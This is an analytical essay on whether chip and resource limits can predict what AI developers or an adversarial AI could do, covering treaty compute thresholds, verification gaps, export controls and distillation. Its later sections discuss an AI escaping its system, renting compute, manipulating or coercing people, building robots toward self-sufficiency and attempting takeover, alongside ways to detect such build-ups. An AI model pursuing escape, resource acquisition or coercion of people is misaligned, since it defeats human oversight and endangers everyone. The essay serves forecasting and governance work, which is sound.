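Suppose someone has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and keeps them 30% busy. Together the chips do 3 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. A model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and produces 50 tokens a second uses 10¹³ operations a second, so the chips can run three million copies. If someone finds a way to get the same quality of output with a tenth of the operations, the same chips can run thirty million copies, and an inspector who only counts chips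 would not detect the increase.

Memory usually limits the number of copies further. A model that does 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token typically uses about 100 billion weights per token. Stored at one byte each, these weights take up 100 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80. Suppose the operator therefore splits the model across groups of eight chips. Each group has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 540 after loading the weights. All the copies in a group share those weights, but each needs its own working memory for the text it is processing.

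Running three million copies would put 240 in each group, with 2.25 gigabytes of working memory each. If a long task needs 10 gigabytes per copy, only 54 copies fit in a group, and the whole stock of chips can run 675,000. The tenfold saving in arithmetic would then add no copies unless each copy used less memory. Each chip would also have to read nearly all of its memory for every token. At 50 tokens a second, that is 4 terabytes a second per chip, somewhat more than an H100 can read, so the copies would run a little slower.

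A limit that rules out millions of copies does little to rule out a single copy, though. In this example, two H100s have enough memory to run one. They would cost about $60,000 at 2025 prices, and no proposed treaty would require registering so few chips.

### From chips to training runs

Governments have mostly set compute thresholds for training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

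The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place or one network would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

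The table combines the copies calculation with their estimates of how long different chip stocks would take to reach the two limits. The training times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% chip utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Copies, ignoring memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 7 days | 2 years | 480 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 28 hours | 117 days | 3,000 |
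| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 3 hours | 12 days | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 100 seconds | 3 hours | 3 million |

MIRI chose 16 chips partly because a banned training run on that many would take two years, which is impractically long. A lower limit would be harder to enforce and would affect more hobbyists. The choice of 10²⁴ FLOP is less certain. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they set the threshold slightly below the compute used to train models near the leading edge in August 2025.

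### How inspectors could check

A chip registry would track each new chip from the factory until it is destroyed. In principle this works for any number of chips, because inspectors can start at the few factories that make them. Chips already sold are much harder to account for.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is more than 60,000 times MIRI's limit, though these chips are not necessarily hidden.

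Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's help because, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, their cooling equipment is distinctive. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents might cover only 2,000 square metres, yet it needs cooling towers of a kind that few American commercial buildings of that size have. A data centre with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

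Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant 10-megawatt load is easy to see, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw loads like that, and inspectors would have to visit to tell them apart. A 100-kilowatt load is about what a medium-sized business uses, and there are millions of those.

These estimates assume that nobody is hiding chips. If a state tried to, Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not confidently rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly finds that a secret underwater data center would be feasible at that scale only under demanding conditions, mainly because the chips need so much maintenance.

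Inspections can show whether a building contains chips, but only after someone suspects that it does. Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for finding stocks of 100 chips or more and only somewhat useful for 16. Under their draft, countries would bring sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years.

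Finding the chips also doesn't show what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check this for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. The chips could report on their own work, or separate devices could record the data passing between them. Sensors could measure physical signs such as power use, and inspectors would compare the readings with the work the owner had declared. The other three ways are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

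With sensors, as with the accounts at a nuclear plant, a small violation can pass for measurement error. If the sensors at a site with 100,000 chips were accurate to 1%, the owner could use the equivalent of 1,000 chips for undeclared work. By the earlier arithmetic, that is enough to run up to 30,000 copies of the example model, or to finish a banned training run in 12 days.

Reports from the chips themselves could be far more precise, if inspectors could trust them. The H100 counts its operations, but Ansari notes that NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and that an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Replacing insecure chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million new H100s would cost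 $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

One promising method for locating chips relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can't locate a chip that doesn't reply, which might be hidden, broken or switched off.

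| Method | Smallest stock it would miss | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | In principle none, for new chips | Chips sold earlier or smuggled |
| Satellite images | Somewhere below 10,000 | Small sites with ordinary cooling |
| Electricity records | Somewhere below 10,000 | Other businesses with constant loads |
| Inspections | Somewhere below 100 | Places nobody suspects |
| Sensors at declared sites | Their margin of error, such as 1,000 in 100,000 | Work at undeclared sites |
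| Reports from the chips | In principle none, for suitable chips | Older chips and chips someone has tampered with |

Baker and colleagues classify satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. But hiding a data centre takes builders and technicians, who might talk. Developing a model can also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. Leaks will become less likely if AI takes over more of the work.

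### Why the same chips allow more each year

Treaty designers most often use an estimate from Ho et al. (2024) that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) still uses it, alongside newer Epoch AI figures showing that the computing power a dollar buys rises 1.37-fold a year and that spending on the largest training runs rises 3.5-fold. Together, the threefold and 1.37-fold rates would cut the cost of training a model to a given level of ability about fourfold a year.

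At a threefold annual gain, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four, without taking any longer. Within a few years, it would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip reporting will become widespread in five and a half to eight years, by which time the same run would need 15 to 240 chips.

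That is an extrapolation, and progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' average progress. They propose restricting research into better training methods as well as training compute, because models could otherwise keep improving under a fixed compute limit.

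A treaty that slowed progress would also give violators a reason to train for longer. In a fast-moving field, a developer who starts a very long run loses to one who starts later with better chips and methods and more money. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting,

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware, software and investment. At the current rates this is about four and a half months. If a treaty cut growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, it would be about two years, which is how long 16 H100-equivalents take to reach MIRI's ban. Running for that long would give whistleblowers and inspectors more time to discover the project, however.

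Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company could train a powerful model, keep it private and use it to train a smaller model that stays under the legal limit. A rule that counts only the smaller model's training run would miss the compute used to train the powerful one.

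A model can also do better by reasoning at greater length before it answers. This weakens a limit on training, because a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. But it makes the number of chips more important for running the model. If each task takes ten times as many tokens, three million copies will finish only as many tasks as 300,000 did before.

The chips also don't all have to be in one place. Extrapolating from much smaller experiments, Rahman estimates that developers could exceed every current training threshold using sites too small for any proposed register, though this would cost more than using a single data centre. Rahman considers chip tracking one of the best countermeasures.

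Baker and colleagues conclude that controlling compute cannot keep a fixed level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments and companies prepare defences against abilities that will later need little compute.

### Chinese laboratories under export controls

The United States has already tested part of this reasoning by restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, in October 2022 and October 2023. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expressed the hope behind the policy in the title of a 2022 analysis, *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

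The controls seem to have kept China's stock small. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million chips to China, about 6% of the world total. That count may be too low, because Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s. Assessments of China's own chips also differ. Ansari cites one in which China's manufacturing is generations behind in key areas and another in which its recent chips are approaching parity with Western designs.

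Chinese models came much closer to American ones than that share of chips would suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A year later, the best downloadable models were Chinese and still only some months behind the strongest American ones.

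American officials attribute much of this to distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

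The two explanations have different implications for a forecast based on chips. If distillation was the main reason, Chinese laboratories were relying partly on computing that American companies had already done, and they might struggle to overtake the models they were learning from. If better methods were the main reason, building such models took less computing than the officials who designed the controls had assumed, and the laboratories would keep that advantage even if they lost access to American models. The public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

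Chinese companies could also use NVIDIA chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them in data centres in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States responded by requiring a licence, from 19 November 2026, for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026).

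It is too early to see the rule's effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all remote access. That would be a serious delay, but Moonshot would still release new models.

The small gap shows that a country's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how good its best model will be. It does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how much better Chinese models would be without them. A forecaster who had counted every chip in China would have missed the chips rented elsewhere, and would also have needed to know how much more developers could achieve with each operation. Tighter controls might also backfire over time. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which very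 strict export controls push the other country to develop its own industry faster.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

Chips and fissile material both have civilian and military uses, take expensive plants to produce, and come through a supply chain that a few countries can control. Inspectors can count both and check an owner's records against what they find on site. The comparison is closest for new chips, which inspectors could track from the factory.

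AI chips are harder to track across borders than nuclear material, because instruments can detect radioactive material in transit but a smuggled chip looks like any other electronic part. Someone who steals a model's weights can also copy them as often as they like, which is impossible with plutonium.

The biggest difference between AI chips and plutonium is that a developer with a fixed number of chips can pass a threshold of ability just by learning to use them better. Experts disagree about the least plutonium that a weapon needs, but the physics of a chain reaction keeps that amount from falling threefold every year. A state with too little nuclear material for a weapon today will therefore still have too little in ten years if it acquires no more.

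Warning times are also shorter for chips than for uranium. Uranium enriched for a power station needs months of further processing before anyone can use it in a weapon. A data centre that serves ordinary customers already has everything it needs for a banned training run, and 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish one at MIRI's limit in about three hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that destroying the existing chips and the factories might extend the warning to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using current AI.

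Chips are easier to police than enriched uranium in one respect, because they need constant power, cooling and repair to keep working, while uranium can sit in a tunnel for decades unattended. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a hidden site with 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour, and its operators would need a steady supply of parts and people to keep it running.

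## How fast an AI could add to its holdings and do without people

A count of an adversary's chips or machines supports a forecast only for as long as it would take the adversary to get more. That time is the doubling time of its holdings multiplied by log₂(N/H), where N/H is the margin.

Suppose an AI controls 10,000 robots and would need 10 million to carry out some act. It would have enough in about ten years if the number of robots doubled every year, or in about two and a half years if the number doubled every three months.

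An error in the robot count matters much less here than an error in the doubling time. If the AI has 100,000 robots, ten times the estimate, it still needs 6.6 doublings, so the time falls from ten years to 6.6. If its robots double ten times as fast as estimated, the time falls to one year.

The formula applies to holdings that produce more of themselves, such as robots that build robots. It fails for anything an AI can buy, rent or take, because a single transaction can multiply its holdings. For those resources, a forecaster needs to know how much other people have and how easily the AI could get access to it.

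### Money and rented chips

An AI's money and rented computing power can grow within days or weeks. The chips are already running in data centres, so a customer with 100 of them can rent 100,000 more if it can pay and an owner has them available. An H100 costs about $18 a day, counting electricity and its 2023 purchase price spread over five years. At that rate, 100,000 would cost about $54 million a month, before the owner's other costs and profit. Computing power is then limited by money, which is harder to forecast because one successful investment or fraud can suddenly increase how much the AI has.

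In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that escapes the system it runs on and acquires resources by itself. In June 2026, they judged that existing systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities this would require, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly.

### People who act for an AI

People already have hands, vehicles and access to buildings, and they may act for an AI because it pays, persuades or deceives them. Someone doing an ordinary paid task may not know what it contributes to. Forecasters cannot count the people an AI might recruit the way they can count robots.

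*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics. They discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, if the people were willing. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't be willing.

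In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed labour to be the first stage of very rapid industrial growth. They estimate that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as the average. They guess that physical output might rise tenfold if AI raised most workers towards that level, firms were better run and more people took manual jobs. One reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since many office workers might prefer lower incomes to manual work. Another argued that the estimate could be far too low if the best workers are many times better than the average.

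The discussion so far concerns people who cooperate. An adversary that needed millions of helpers would have to keep them working even though any of them could refuse or talk to the authorities. An act that needs only a few people is much harder to rule out on these grounds.

### Counting robots

An AI wouldn't have to persuade robots to work for it, but someone has to build them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years.

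Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster. The market research firm IDC put 2025 shipments at about 18,000, up 508% (CGTN, 2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, up 432% on a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). At that pace, shipments double about every five months.

Forecasters have underestimated humanoid robot shipments. In April 2026, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted that shipments would grow by nearly 95% a year, to more than 510,000 robots by 2030. Growth at that rate from 18,000 in 2025 implies about 35,000 in 2026. Another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted more than 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Morgan Stanley began the year expecting China to ship 14,000 humanoids in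 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and, by June, to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

Even past shipments of humanoid robots are uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the world total at just over 22,000 for the first half of the year, while Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports an industry estimate of more than 40,000 from China alone. If growth continued at one doubling every five months, this roughly 1.8-fold difference would move the date of any later milestone by only about four months.

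Most of these robots do little physical work that an adversary could use. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% went to entertainment, research or data collection, and 13% to manufacturing. Cotra thinks control software limits humanoids more than their bodies do. If she is right, better software could make the existing robots far more useful. Lee thinks the hardware also falls well short, especially in hands and durability.

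### Factories, chip plants and electricity

A large factory usually takes one to two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The fastest take about six months; Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Chip plants take longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

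These delays are most useful in short forecasts. If a chip plant takes three years to build, next year's supply can come only from plants that already exist or are under construction. The delay limits supply less over a longer period, because a builder with enough machinery can start eight plants at once and finish them all in three years.

Binder calculated how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and all the output of factories, mines and power plants went into building more of them. He used US government tables that record what each industry buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each one needs. With equipment running at emergency levels, his central estimate is a continuous growth rate of 0.788 a year, which means doubling in about ten and a half months.

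Today's economy grows more slowly mainly because it lacks the workers to staff extra factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. A robot that cost $30,000 and did the work of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

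Industry could not shift to rapid growth at once, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Even an AI that could run every factory tomorrow would still wait years for much more electricity.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that self-replicating robots would take around a year to first double in number, assuming abundant AI labour and current physical technology. They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling each time the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold increase would take between two and seven and a half years, instead of ten at a constant growth rate.

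| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, at the 2025 rate | 8 years | 80 years |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels | Nearly 2 years | Nearly 20 years |
| Automated economy, existing methods | About 1 year | 10 years |
| Automated economy, methods chosen for speed | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years |
| Humanoid shipments, at the recent rate | 5 months | 4 years |
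| A rat population in good conditions | 6 weeks | 14 months |

The estimate of four to eight months comes from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), which allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and production methods from earlier decades. Davidson and Hadshar include the rats to suggest how fast complex things can reproduce. One reader objected that evolution did not select for the fastest possible rate, so machines might reproduce faster.

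Other readers thought the forecasts were too fast. One complained that robot factories can't be made from nothing and that energy and raw material prices would soar. Part of the answer is that mining, by Binder's figures, is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would slow growth only a little. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold.

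Another reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make more panels. Someone replied that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. The time panels take to collect that energy is therefore an engineering limit that better technology could shorten.

Chips are a more serious gap in the analysis. A commenter on Binder's first article argued that chip production might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he had not investigated the question in detail. Even an input that makes up a small share of the total can limit everything that depends on it if it has no substitute, as Germany found with aviation fuel.

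Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had established very little about how likely it was. Possibility is the right thing to study in a forecast about an adversary, because the forecaster wants the shortest time in which the adversary could succeed. Binder's one-year figure is not that minimum, because it assumes no new technology. But it also assumes that a whole economy is working towards growth, which an AI acting against people's wishes could not count on.

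### Doing without people

An AI is self-sufficient if it can keep itself powered, repaired and supplied with chips without human labour. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra set a somewhat stricter test, which is whether a population of AIs, with all its robots and factories, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and chips, and maintain the power stations that run them.

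Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He doubts that robots will soon be durable enough to do without human mechanics. A factory can sustain a number of working robots equal to its annual output multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. Keeping 10 million robots working takes a million replacements a year if each lasts ten years, but 520 million a year if each lasts a week. Repairs would reduce the number of replacements, but robots would have to do the repairs.

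Lee also thinks much of the knowledge needed to run a chip plant exists only in the heads of its staff. If they all disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this work because chips are so profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

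Binder argues that a few jobs robots can't do would not hold an automated economy back for long. If people still had to do one job in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But this works only if people cooperate. Even one essential job in a thousand that no robot can do would stop an AI trying to survive without them.

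Cotra points out that until AIs are self-sufficient, killing everyone would doom the AIs too. An AI that wants to survive therefore has a reason to keep people alive and working. This helps predict what the AI would choose to do, but not what it could do. An AI that will need people to repair its power supply next year is no less able to attack them today. The dependence would not restrain an AI that did not care about its own survival, such as one whose goal would be complete once a particular event happened, and it might not restrain one that wrongly believed it could manage without people.

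An AI could also take control without killing the people it needs. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while still relying on people for important physical work, and could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lack. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If automation cut that number to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubts the number will fall that far soon, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, a factory that depends on a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine.

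### Signs of a build-up

Cotra suggests that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would try to depend less on people, so observers could watch for steps in that direction. She wants researchers to map everything that goes into producing and running AI, and to track how many people that work still requires.

Bollinger and colleagues asked what outsiders could learn from open-source intelligence, meaning information anyone can lawfully obtain. They interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 kinds of evidence that an AI might be operating outside human control. Several of these concern resources. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings might reveal that an organisation's AI is gaining a larger role than its managers intended. Public information about internet hosting might show that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself elsewhere.

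Bollinger and colleagues rated procurement records and similar documents as easy to use but only moderately informative. Signs of copying would be much more informative, but are hard to detect without a regulator's access to private data. Their interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, although this is less useful when an AI runs on its owner's own machines. They conclude that public evidence alone isn't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Nobody has tested their methods on a real case, because nobody has confirmed one.

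Public evidence is best for things that grow slowly. A chip plant takes years to build in public view, while a sudden increase in rented computing appears first in a cloud company's private records. Official statistics can also arrive too late. IFR published its count of robots for 2025 in late September 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. That delay hardly matters while the number of robots doubles every eight years, but if it doubled every three months, there would be nearly eight times as many robots by the time the count was published.

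## Can the list of a smarter opponent's options be complete?

Most forecasts based on resource limits depend on someone listing every route the opponent could take. American analysts left calutrons off their list of ways Iraq might enrich uranium, even though American engineers had invented them. An AI much more intelligent than the forecasters might find routes that no person would think of, and it would have good reason to look for them, since people guard the routes they know about. The most general objection to predicting what an adversarial AI can't do is therefore that the list may be incomplete, even if the arithmetic for each listed route is correct.

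### Uncontainable agents and rich domains

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice in a game of chess, but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

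An agent is strongly uncontainable when it also knows facts that people don't, and can use them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They would understand a plan to run river water past the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature. Against such an agent, a forecaster can't fix the list by asking more experts to check it, because the experts might cross off the plan that works.

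A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it has too many strategies, in too irregular a pattern, for people to find all the best ones, and that its known rules don't let people easily prove that a given event or goal is out of reach. Noughts and crosses is not rich, since anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against a perfect player.

Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, argues in *Almost all real-world domains are rich* that nearly everything outside such games is rich, because real things affect each other in so many ways. A player in a real chess match could bribe or drug the opponent, move the pieces while nobody is looking, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. As a rule of thumb, Arbital proposed assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable,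 unless it can do little more than report which mathematical statements have proofs. That figure is meant to encourage caution and isn't based on a calculation.

The second half of the definition matters more for resource forecasts. If the known rules exclude an outcome, the domain is not rich with respect to that outcome, however many strategies it contains. We therefore can't conclude from the world's complexity that a limit will fail without checking whether the rules exclude the particular outcome.

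Yudkowsky's side of the argument accepts several such limits. One is on actuators, since the chess program can't knock over the board without an arm. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes another concession from Arbital, that no agent, however intelligent, could be expected to make gold out of lead with ordinary chemicals. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave atomic nuclei alone, so this limit rules out every chemical recipe, including untried ones. It doesn't rule out other ways of getting gold, such as buying it or using a particle accelerator to knock three protons out of a lead nucleus.

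Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds the case of a search landscape that is perfectly flat except for a single peak, which is too hard to find by computation. An advanced agent might do no better than a person at such a search, since wrong answers give no clue to the right one. Searching for the key to a good cipher is like this, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces the same sort of gibberish as any other wrong key.

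### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a short proof by contradiction that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

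Yampolskiy limits the proof's conclusion to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", and allows that statistical predictions can still beat chance. Even exact prediction is sometimes possible. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that a very simple and closed domain may have a best move that people already know.

Excluding an action takes much less knowledge than predicting one. White has 20 legal first moves in chess. A novice can't tell which of them a strong program will choose, but knows that it won't move its queen, because pawns and other pieces block every path. The novice needs only the rules to know this, so step 2 of the proof doesn't apply. The rules also set a resource limit on the whole game. We can know, without listing the possible games, that a player with only a king left can't checkmate, however well it plays.

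People can also predict some outcomes better than the moves that lead to them. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an ordinary player can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but can confidently predict that it will win. This should worry a forecaster who can't think of a way for an AI to do something, because if a feasible way exists, a sufficiently capable AI will probably find it.

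In an older debate on a similar question, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge suggested in 1993 that creating superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable. Nick Bostrom replied in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 1998) that this was "a very strong claim", and that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to influence what happened afterwards. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought people could at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. He also mentioned the common claim that everything those laws allow would become possible once superhuman intelligence existed. If that is right, forecasters can use only physical limits, which are usually the loosest.

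### The argument over a nanotechnology plan

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal tried to rule out one plan by showing that it needed too much computation. Yudkowsky had described an AI that orders proteins from laboratories and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins would assemble into a microscopic factory, which would build self-copying machines that killed everyone at the same time. Titotal asked whether an AI could work all this out in advance, with almost no experiments.

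The argument started from a much easier problem, calculating a material's band gap. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in the material can't have, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. In principle the Schrödinger equation gives the answer, but describing *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each direction takes about K³ᴺ numbers. For 28 electrons and ten points, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the universe.

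Physicists therefore use approximations. A simple one, LDA, takes time proportional to N³ but often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A better one, GW, takes time proportional to N⁴. Titotal assumed that LDA took one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer. The last row below extends the same assumptions to a larger system.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
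| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |
| 109,768 | 2,500 years | 280 million years |

Even the most accurate version of GW in titotal's comparison was off by 8% for diamond's band gap. Designing a microscopic factory would be far harder than finding a band gap, so titotal was more than 99% confident that at least one step of the plan would be impossible for an AI to compute. The AI would have to experiment instead, which takes time, produces mistakes and gives people chances to notice.

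One critic replied that after a proof of this kind the AI just has to "step outside of your model" or try something titotal hadn't considered. The same critic pointed out that a problem that is hard in general may be easy in a particular case. *10 quick takes about AGI*, another forum post, makes the same objection to any use of complexity theory to set limits on AI. Other commenters thought that an AI could copy things that already work in nature without simulating them.

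Titotal answered with a parody in which someone claims that a newly started AI, shut in a box, could kill everyone within a minute by creating a burst of gamma rays. When shown that this is impossible, the person replies that the AI is much smarter than we are and would think of something else, so no evidence could count against the claim.

Titotal gave good reasons to doubt one plan, but said only that this "opens up the possibility" that all such plans would fail. The critic was right that doubts about one plan don't show that all of them would fail. But saying that an AI would find another plan assumes that a workable one exists, and referring to an unspecified plan isn't evidence that it does.

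What matters is whether the alternatives would fail for the same reason. If each of *k* plans has an independent probability *p* of being workable, the chance that at least one is workable is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of 100 independent plans has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. If every plan depends on the same impossible calculation, that chance stays near 1%. Titotal's argument is therefore strongest against plans that need unfamiliar technology to work the first time, and it has little bearing on plans that use ordinary weapons or existing organisations.

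### What machine learning did to the calculation

Titotal was unsure whether machine learning would help with band gaps, and some colleagues were dismissive. In November 2026, *mlGW* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues) reported GW-level predictions for a silicon cluster with 30,115 atoms and 109,768 valence electrons, the outer electrons that such calculations track. The main computation took about 19,800 core-hours, or under a week on 128 cores. The table above gives 280 million years for a system of that size.

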